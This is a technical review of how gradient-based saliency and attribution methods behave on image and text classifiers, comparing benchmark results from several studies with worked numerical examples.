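Grad-CAM scored 0.31 without filtering. RISE scored highest, at 0.41. It hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's output. But RISE took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered plain gradient took less than a second.

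Part of the improvement comes from tuning the filter to this score. A second measure, which correlates attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed (0.40 before and 0.39 after for the plain gradient). Muzellec and colleagues argue that this measure favours fine patterns, which they call noise. That label is right only for some purposes. For example, when max-pooling discards a value because its neighbour is larger, a tiny change to that value really has no effect by that route. Filtering makes the map somewhat less accurate about single pixels but a better guide to regions, which are usually what people want to know about.

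### Tests with a planted answer

One can test whether a map highlights the right part of an image by building images in which that part is known. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built each image by stacking two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a square crossed by lines, which gave no information about it. The digit was on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

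Shah and colleagues trained networks to classify images containing a digit and a square, one above the other, with the digit sometimes on top and sometimes below. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square changed almost none of the predictions, so a map of what the prediction depended on should highlight only the digit. But the gradient maps of normally trained networks highlighted both. When the networks were instead trained on images with the digit always on top, the gradient highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of the square feature leakage, because the map also marks places where the digit appears in other images.

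A classifier with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose either input can carry the signal, which is 1 or −1 depending on the class, while the other input is 0. The function f = x1 + x2 classifies every case correctly. At (1, 0) its gradient is (1, 1), although x2 contributes nothing. The slope for x2 is correct, since a signal there would change the score. Gradient × input correctly gives the contributions as (1, 0). But it wouldn't necessarily fix the maps of the stacked blocks, because the pixels of the square aren't all zero.

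Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. For a simplified version of their data, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can appear, and zero where it never appears.

"Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?" also tests ordinary images, where nobody knows which pixels are informative. It ranks each image's pixels by the size of the gradient, then trains one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked pixels. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the network trained on the bottom-ranked pixels was more accurate whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept.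 Results for simpler networks were mixed, with the top-ranked pixels giving higher accuracy on house numbers and roughly the same accuracy on clothing. The result for residual networks is a serious problem for anyone who uses gradients to find informative pixels, but it is weaker evidence about the original classifier, because a retrained network can use pixels that the original ignored.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele controlled what the classifier could use. They arranged photographs in 2 by 2 grids, using only those that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method for each test. The score was the share of positive attribution that fell in the correct cell, so a uniform map would score 0.25.

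In the first test, the network processed the whole grid. Pixel-level gradient maps were so noisy that positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. But some of the attribution outside the cell may have been correct, because if two cells show different breeds of dog, features of one can raise the score of the other.

The second test removed this ambiguity by giving each cell its own classifier, with no connection to the other cells, so any attribution outside the cell was certainly wrong. The gradient methods now scored almost perfectly, because the slope for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM did worse. When Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, it highlighted both, although only the top-left cell could affect the score.

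Grad-CAM makes this error because it averages the slopes. Suppose a channel that detects dogs has an activation of 4 in both of these cells and 0 in the other two. The slope is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 everywhere else, so the average is 1/4. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 1/4 and gives each cell a score of 1. Multiplying each activation by the slope in its own cell would give the top-left cell a score of 4 and the other a score of 0.

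Another reason Grad-CAM did well in the first test is that it explained only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied gradient × input and Integrated Gradients to the same layer, the two methods did about as well as Grad-CAM.

Blurring had a similar effect. On a network called VGG-11, pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps located the correct cell better than Grad-CAM once Rao and colleagues had blurred them heavily, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels in images 448 pixels wide. The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same images more often, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80. So the scattered points contain information about regions, but it becomes visible only after a blur that destroys all fine detail.

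Blurring gradient × input maps worked on VGG-11 but not on a version with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes the signs of each layer's inputs nearly random and moves the information about what helps or hurts a class into the biases, which gradient × input leaves out.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the comparison to seven convolutional networks and added LRP, which did best overall in the first test. They used the ε rule for the fully connected layers and mostly the z+ rule for the convolutional ones. Maps made with the z+ rule alone barely depend on the class, but this combination lets the class change the brightness of whole regions, which raises its score because the test scores whole cells. The test also counts only positive attributions, which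 helps the z+ rule because it favours them. LRP's results were very sensitive to how strongly its rules favoured positive attributions.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most of these tests used convolutional networks. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The networks were:

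- ResNet-50, a convolutional network
- ViT-B/16, a plain vision transformer, in which every patch can attend to every other
- Swin-B, PVT-v2-B2 and MaxViT-S, transformers that restrict or simplify attention to save computation
- MobileViT-v2, a mixture of convolutions and attention
- two sizes of EfficientViT, which replaces the softmax in attention with a cheaper linear formula.

They measured location in two ways. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies in a rectangle around the object. A random pixel passes 61% of the time, because the objects are large and mostly central. The stricter measure is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the object's outline, for which a random map gets 0.18. In the table, the first number is the pointing game and the second is the share inside the outline, where they computed it:

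| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82, 0.44 | 0.65, 0.30 | 0.66, 0.38 |
| Gradient × input | 0.86, 0.44 | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92, – | 0.64, – | 0.90, – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97, 0.46 | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.92, 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.40 | 0.92, 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.93, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.27 |
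| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.44 | 0.56, 0.30 |

VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, while SmoothGrad takes the average. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher derivatives to weight each position separately.

Grad-CAM ranked at or near the top on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but did worse than a randomly chosen pixel on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to EfficientViT-B2's linear attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every position. Its final features vary much less from place to place than Swin-B's, so the peak of the map can land away from the object.

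Grad-CAM++ already failed on the plain transformer. It computes its weights by dividing by a sum of higher derivatives, which can come close to zero when many patches influence each other. Tiny changes to the image then change the map enormously. For 100 images on ViT-B/16, the median change was 2.0 on the study's scale and the largest was 523, while Grad-CAM's median was 0.24.

Across all pairs of networks, the average rank correlation between the methods' pointing-game results was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. How the methods rank on one network therefore poorly predicts how they rank on another. The networks differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not explain all of the difference in rankings.

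The results also depend on how location is measured. Grad-CAM got a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, but only 51% to 60% of its total score lay inside the outlines. By this stricter measure, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, and no method put more than 60% inside on any network. Highlighting areas outside the outlines isn't necessarily a fault, since a classifier may recognise a boat partly by the water, and a faithful map would then highlight the water too.

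Nishankar and colleagues also tried to measure faithfulness directly, by changing random sets of 224 features and correlating the effect on the output with the attributions. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and did not distinguish the methods. This may be partly because each set covers less than half a percent of a 224 by 224 map, and because the researchers first took absolute values of all attributions, so evidence against a class counted as evidence for it.

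### Training changes the map

The map also depends on the network's training. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error. If each input number can change by up to ε, and the error is roughly linear over that range, the worst alteration raises the error by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Adversarial training therefore penalises steep slopes on all pixels, including those that don't help to classify the image. In Shah and colleagues' stacked images, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. On ordinary images, the top-ranked pixels were now the more informative ones.

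In March 2026, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reported a cost. It compared normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that blurs the feature maps early in the network. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet). For plain gradient maps, the results were:

| Dataset | Measure | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
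|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

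Sparsity is higher when a few pixels hold most of the map's total score. Instability is how much the map changes relative to the class scores after a small change to the image. Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable by this measure. Smoothing recovered some of the stability while keeping most of the sparsity, though it recovered almost no stability on CIFAR-10.

The loss of stability may be less worrying than it looks, because the measure divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training is meant to keep those scores from changing, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before. When the researchers added noise to the images and compared the maps, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing helped further.

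They also showed plain gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the sufficiency of the explanation at 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. They rated their trust in the classification at 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. Asked which map was easiest to understand, 58% chose the smoothed version, 27% the adversarial one and 15% the normal one. These ratings measure plausibility, which can mislead, since the students put more trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate.

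Other changes to training can also sharpen maps. *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) reduces the correlation between a network's internal features and trains it to give the same prediction when low-gradient pixels are missing. The resulting maps look more concentrated on the object, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. On handwritten digits, removing the highest-scoring pixels also lowered accuracy faster. That could mean that the maps are better at identifying important pixels, or that the new network is more sensitive to missing ones.

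### The test can change the winner

Even for one network and one set of maps, the ranking depends on how one removes the pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) showed this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They deleted image patches in order of attribution and measured the model's average confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful.

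They replaced the patches with black, with white, or with the lowest intensity in the scan. A fourth option, attention masking, leaves the image alone and excludes the patches from the transformer's attention, so the model computes its answer without them. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
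| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method was clearly better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. The black was far darker than anything in the test scans, so the model's confidence probably collapsed because the images looked unusual. With attention masking, all three methods were clearly better than the random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider masking the most principled way to remove a patch, and their results support using it for transformers.

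Under attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which weights attention by the gradient of the class, tied at 0.336. Rollout was ahead when only the first 30% of deletions counted, and Grad-CAM was ahead when patches were restored to an empty image. The differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so neither method is clearly better.

Whether a map is specific to one class made a larger difference. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, so they are at a disadvantage when a test measures confidence in one class. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights.

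The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. A map can be faithful to a poor model, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the rankings may differ for a better model. In the paper's malignant example, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, including those that did much worse than Grad-CAM in the deletion test, so a radiologist looking at them could not have told which were more faithful.

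## What do the maps highlight in text?

In the base version of BERT, the gradient has 768 values per token, but a saliency map gives each token a single score. The way the values are combined can change which word scores highest.

### From many slopes to one score

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, list four common choices. If a token has the embedding (e1, …, ed) and the slopes (g1, …, gd), they are:

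- the mean, (g1 + … + gd)/d
- the L1 norm, |g1| + … + |gd|
- the L2 norm, √(g1² + … + gd²)
- the dot product with the embedding, g1·e1 + … + gd·ed.

The dot product is gradient × input, added up over the embedding.

Suppose a classifier reads the tokens "fun" and "dull", with embeddings a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 2), and computes the score for "positive" as 2·a1 + 4·b1 − 3·b2. The score is 6 + 4 − 6 = 4, and the four choices give:

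| Token | Slopes | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fun | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| dull | (4, −3) | 0.5 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

Both norms rank "dull" first, while the dot product ranks "fun" first and shows that "dull" counts against the class. Replacing the embedding of "dull" with zeros raises the score from 4 to 6, which confirms that "dull" was lowering it. The mean can also be negative, but here it is positive for both tokens because it does not include the embedding.

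The L2 norm measures sensitivity, the steepest rate at which the score can change as the embedding moves. Moving "dull" by 0.1 in the steepest direction therefore raises the score by 0.5. The dot product estimates the word's contribution to the score, with the zero vector as the baseline. The mean is harder to justify. It measures how the score changes when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, which has no particular meaning. With hundreds of slopes, the positive and negative ones also largely cancel.

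### The gradient of a small attention classifier

Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient exactly for a classifier with a single attention layer and a linear output. With one attention head, let α_t be the attention weight of token t, m_t its match score, and c_t the class score the model would give if token t received all the attention. The actual class score is then f = Σ α_t·c_t. Taking the dot product of their gradient with the token's embedding gives

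α_t·c_t + α_t·m_t·(c_t − f)

The first term is the token's share of the class score. The second is the token's effect on its own attention weight, and extra attention raises the score only if c_t is above f. (This assumes a positive match score.)

Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.5, with c_t = −2, m_t = 1 and f = 1. Its dot product is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so it counts strongly against the class. An attention map would show only the 0.5, since attention weights are never negative. Lopardo and colleagues show a similar case in a real text. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only the dot product and LIME marked it as negative. Both attention maps ranked "popular" first, and no other method did.

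For this classifier, they also prove that LIME's coefficient for a word in a long text is approximately 1.5 times the difference between α_t·c_t and the same quantity for the "unknown" token that LIME replaces the word with. LIME and the dot product therefore both include the word's share of the score, but LIME compares it with the replacement token's share. The proof assumes that no word occurs twice, and the classifier lacks the residual connections and multiple layers of a full transformer.

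### Three tests on text classifiers

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tested such scores on real networks in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They shuffled sentences from posts in 20 newsgroups and from positive and negative Yelp reviews, then joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. After a network had classified a hybrid document, they checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a document of the predicted class. The table gives the range of success rates over five networks per dataset, four of them wholly or partly recurrent and one convolutional.

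| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 66–70% | 19–22% |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 61–70% | 25–79% |
| Gradient, dot product | 77–88% | 59–89% |
| Integrated Gradients, dot product | 84–90% | 60–89% |
| ε-LRP | 84–92% | 79–89% |
| LIMSSE | 91–94% | 83–89% |

LIMSSE is their variant of LIME that runs the network on passages of one to six words.

On the reviews, the L2 norm did no better than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues suspect this is because the norm can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. In a document classified as positive, a word from a scathing sentence may have the largest norm, which counts as a miss. On the convolutional networks, the dot product and ε-LRP had the same success rates (86% and 89%), as expected, since the two are equivalent in ReLU networks.

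A second test used networks that read the start of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. When the prediction was right, the L2 norm ranked the subject highest in 19% to 63% of cases, depending on the network, the dot product in 56% to 81%, and ε-LRP in 86% to 91%. LIMSSE scored 62% to 67%, about the same as always choosing the last word before the verb, because its passages are too short to connect a verb with a distant subject.

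Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, reached a more favourable view of the L2 norm. They trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. They averaged five measures:

- agreement with the words that people marked as important
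- how well the map predicts the model's confidence
- the loss of performance as they masked the highest-scoring words
- whether models that process a text similarly get similar maps
- whether texts that a model processes similarly get similar maps.

A gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of model and task, but mostly when it used the L2 norm. For BERT on the sentence pairs, gradient × input scored 0.80 with the L2 norm and 0.36 with the mean. LIME scored 0.81 and a random map scored 0.20.

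For gradient × input, Atanasova and colleagues aggregated the products of slopes and embedding numbers, not the slopes alone. The mean of these products is the dot product divided by a constant, so it ranks tokens in the same order as the dot product. Their "mean" version, which did poorly, is therefore essentially the dot product that did well for Poerner and colleagues. The L2 norm of the products loses the sign. For "dull", the products are 4 and −6, so the norm is about 7.2, which again ranks it above "fun" at 6.

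The two studies score maps on different criteria. Finding a word that supports the predicted class requires the sign, while a map can score well on several of the five measures by marking only which words are influential. The average also mixes faithfulness with plausibility, since it includes agreement with people. Atanasova and colleagues found that models whose maps scored high on faithfulness did not necessarily score high on that agreement.

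Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided judging maps by human opinion or by deleting words. They planted artificial tokens in film reviews and Wikipedia comments and set the labels by one of three rules:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second special token is also present.
- The order of two tokens determines the label.

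Adding these examples made each training set 20% larger. The resulting models classified nearly 100% of new texts with planted tokens correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%, so the planted tokens must have determined the predictions. The table shows what share of the planted tokens appeared at the top of the ranking for one dataset of short film reviews, where the top is first place for a single token and the first two places for a pair.

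| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, dot product | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

On an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, the L2 norm found only about half of the tokens in the ordered pairs, usually one of the two, and the dot product did much better. On BERT, the ranking reversed, and the L2 norm scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on all nine combinations of dataset and rule. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. BERT's normalisation also makes gradient × input cancel out, which hurts the dot product but not the norm.

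Normalisation probably also explains why Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave the same results as the dot product on BERT. If shrinking the embeddings towards zero leaves the output unchanged, the slopes along the path differ only by a common factor, so the ranking stays the same. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline raised the share found for single tokens in this dataset from 0.29 to 0.71.

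Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for finding simple shortcuts in BERT, and their results support this recommendation. The verb-agreement results for Llama-3.2-1B showed that it doesn't apply to every transformer.

### How far the methods disagree

In one film review that Bastings and colleagues show, the L2 norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, the dot product and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients placed it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on famous names could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method they chose.

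Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a word that strongly opposes the predicted class can correctly come first in an unsigned map and last in a signed one. But the difference between signed and unsigned maps doesn't explain why two signed methods would disagree, or why the best method changes with the network. Lopardo and colleagues cite experiments by Neely and colleagues in which the rankings from different methods were poorly correlated, particularly in complex settings. Neely and colleagues conclude that, without a known correct answer, agreement between methods is not a good test of any of them.

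A surprising word in a map may still be one the network relies on. In a post about electronics, ε-LRP highlighted the surname "Kolstad", which a human annotator had not marked as relevant. Poerner and colleagues found that 11 of the name's 13 appearances in the newsgroup data were in the electronics group, so the network had probably learned to associate it with the topic. The map was less plausible than the human annotation, but it may well have been more faithful to how the network classified the post.

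### Long prompts

Large language models often read thousands of tokens before they write one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long, unrelated text and asked for the password at the end. They then measured what share of the total score fell on the relevant parts, which were the opening instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the shares were:

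| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Gradient × input | 12.2% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| ABO | 41.8% | 31.7% | 25.5% | 18.8% |

AT2, which uses a linear model, was the best of the seven existing methods at most lengths. ABO, Zhang and colleagues' own method, adds an adjustable amount to the attention each token receives. It searches for the amounts that make the password most probable while keeping their total small, and uses those amounts as the scores.

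The relevant tokens' share of the total score declines with length partly because they become a smaller fraction of the text. At 4,000 tokens, only about 75 are relevant. Even if each scored ten times as high as an irrelevant token, together they would receive only 16% of the total. Relative to the share they would receive if all tokens scored equally, AT2 did better at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. The smaller fraction alone doesn't explain the gradient methods' low shares at 4,000 tokens, which were close to what equal scores would give.

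Zhang and colleagues treat every score on the unrelated text as an error. This is reasonable if the scores are meant to measure each token's contribution to the answer. But a gradient measures how the output would change if a token changed, and a rival password in the unrelated text could change the answer. In another of their experiments, the prompt contained three contradictory passwords, and the models tended to give the first. Some of the gradient's weight on irrelevant tokens may therefore correctly reflect the model's sensitivity to them, as with the uninformative squares in the stacked images.

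They also report that existing methods favour common function words such as "the" and "of", punctuation, and breaks between sentences or paragraphs. Their example map comes from AT2, so it isn't direct evidence about gradient maps.

Gradients did better in a more practical test in the same paper, in which Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often the model still answered correctly. With half the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B was right 79.6% of the time using the gradient norm and 45.5% using equal scores. With 90% gone, the figures were 41.0% and 3.6%, compared with 65.1% for ABO. The gradient can therefore be good enough for discarding half of a prompt even when most of its total score falls on irrelevant text.

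### Attributing more than one word

In most of these tests, the attribution explains the score of a single class or word. When a model is translating a sentence, several next words may be equally good, and explaining just one of them is somewhat arbitrary. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, offer three scores for each input token, each of which takes one backward pass:

- Semantic Scope is the L2 norm of the gradient of one word's score.
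- Fisher Scope measures the token's influence on the whole distribution over possible next words.
- Temperature Scope measures its influence on how confident the model is.

All three start from the model's final hidden vector y, which the model multiplies by a matrix W to score every possible next word. Each uses a direction v in the space of y and measures how strongly each input token can move y in that direction. The score of token t is the L2 norm of vᵀJ_t, where J_t contains the derivatives of y with respect to the token's embedding. For Semantic Scope, v is the row of W for the chosen word.

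Fisher Scope uses the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of change in the distribution. The divergence is zero at the actual input and positive around it, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used. Liu and colleagues choose v as the direction in which a small movement of y changes the distribution most, and they can compute this direction from W and the predicted probabilities.

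For Temperature Scope, v is the direction of y itself, so the score measures how much a token can lengthen or shorten y. A longer y scales up all the word scores and makes the distribution more peaked. If two words have scores of 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 73%. Doubling the length of y changes the scores to 2 and 0 and raises the first word's probability to 88%.

In one example, Semantic Scope traced the word "liberal" in a description of a person to "Columbia", and "conservative" to "the South". To test the scores more systematically, Liu and colleagues replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next word. On Llama-3.2-1B, with passages whose last word depends on distant clues, the average drops were:

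| Ranking | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.19 |
| Gradient × input | 1.28 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 |

Across six models and two datasets, Fisher or Temperature Scope was significantly better than the best alternative in 10 of 12 cases, and Integrated Gradients was best in one. The differences between the gradient methods were mostly small, but all of them were far better than a random ranking. Fisher and Temperature Scope did so well even though neither was given the word the test would measure.

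Semantic Scope is the same kind of score as the one that barely beat chance at finding a verb's subject on the same Llama model. A token can affect the output without being the clue a reader would look for. Liu and colleagues note that early tokens can receive higher scores because they act as attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Erasing such a token may disrupt the prediction for reasons that have little to do with the word itself.

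### Predicting the effect of removing words

A map can also do well on deletion tests for the wrong reason. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a common measure called Soft-NS, which uses each token's score, between 0 and 1, as its probability of staying in the text. The measure is high if the model's output changes little. But a map with higher scores overall keeps more tokens, which helps preserve the output even if the scores are meaningless.

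On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores appeared more faithful than the gradient-based methods, at 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089. However, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while the gradient-based methods kept only 18 to 21.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all the scores in a map to a single power, chosen for each map so that every map keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of the words on average. Taking square roots changes them to 0.9 and 0.3, which keep 60%. Huang and Chan then compare the methods over a range of shares.

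With this correction, gradient × input averaged 0.504 on Llama over five datasets, compared with 0.427 for random scores. No method was consistently best. In the example Huang and Chan plot, most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important words wrongly.

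Huang and Chan also ran the opposite test, which removes the high-scoring words and looks for a large change in the output. Gradient × input beat random scores on Llama, by 0.878 to 0.779, but not on Mistral, where it got 0.493 and random scores got 0.499. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the best average on both models in this test. In a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive", it highlighted the whole phrase, while other methods tended to highlight "positive" or a nearby word. Highlighting "positive" alone would make the negative prediction look like a mistake.

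Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argued in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) that there is no reason to expect an ordinary model's gradient to predict the effect of removing a word, because standard training does nothing to keep the model close to linear over a change that large.

Madsen and colleagues' argument is about guarantees, and they make it while presenting their own interpretable model, Steerling-8B. Gradients can still be useful for ranking words, as they clearly were in Liu and colleagues' tests. But Madsen and colleagues also want an attribution to predict how much the output changes when the text is altered, and they want the model to have been trained on text altered in the same way. Steerling-8B learns by restoring masked tokens, so it has seen many texts with gaps. To score a token, they replace it with the mask and measure the change in the output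 directly, without a gradient.

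## Why do image maps and text maps differ?

People can see a pixel's numbers as brightness or colour, but the numbers in a word's embedding mean nothing to a reader, and a text map shows only a summary of them. These differences could explain why a method behaves differently on images and on text. But researchers usually use different kinds of network for images and text, which could also be the reason. Only a few studies have applied the same methods to both images and text.

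### Predicting the effect of removing features

Ancona and colleagues tested gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion on images and on film reviews. They used a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set S of n features, the attributions add up to the drop in the class score when all the features in S are set to zero:

Σ a_i over S = f(x) − f(x with every feature in S set to 0)

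If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. If n = 1, it is the definition of occlusion.

The toy network shows why a method can't satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. At (2, 1), removing x1, x2 or both lowers the score from 3 to 0. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires the attributions (3, 3), while Sensitivity-2 requires attributions that add up to 3. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n only if the model is linear, at least on the given task. In that case, all five give the same attributions.

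They therefore measured how close each method comes by correlating the summed attributions with the actual drops over 100 random sets of n features for each n. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, ImageNet and IMDB (film reviews).

On the reviews, a network with one hidden layer gave almost perfect correlations for nearly every n with every method. It behaved almost like a linear model, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other words. An LSTM reached the same accuracy, 87.3%, but DeepLIFT failed on it because of the gates. This failure is unrelated to language and could also occur in an image network with gates.

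On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of an attribution wrong. Occlusion best identified the few most important features in all the experiments, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew.

For a handwritten 0, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle, and occlusion didn't. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in order of attribution, the pixels ranked highest by occlusion changed the network's score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, Integrated Gradients' ranking changed it more. The whole empty region is good evidence for a 0, even though any single pixel in it hardly matters to the network. Words hardly interact in this way in the shallow review classifier.

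It is unclear whether image and text maps differ because text is simpler than images or because the networks are different. The closest comparison is between fully connected networks, which Ancona and colleagues trained on both digits and reviews. The methods did differ on at least one of the digit networks, which suggests that the task matters. But the digit networks had two hidden layers and the review network had one, so the extra layer could also be the reason.

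### Randomising an image model and a text model

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the test of replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. They used Inception for images and, for text, a BERT model they had trained to classify the sentiment of short film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. They computed two versions of Integrated Gradients, one with the input multiplier and one with only the averaged gradient.

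On images, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third step on, while those with it still showed the outline of the picture. Structural similarity to the original map was almost twice as high with the multiplier. On text, the maps lost their pattern with or without the multiplier, and their median cosine similarity to the original was close to zero.

They explain that a text map adds up the products of gradients and embedding numbers for each word. The positive and negative products largely cancel, and the numbers in an embedding have no visible structure.

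Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because it affects every word. Suppose a random network gives each input number an independent slope with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If a feature's numbers differ from the baseline by the vector d, its score has mean 0 and standard deviation

s · ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The typical size of a random score is therefore proportional to the feature's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels therefore still stand out, even if one adds up the three colour channels. Word embeddings vary much less in length, particularly in BERT, which normalises them before the first block. Every word then gets a random score of about the same size, and no pattern is left.

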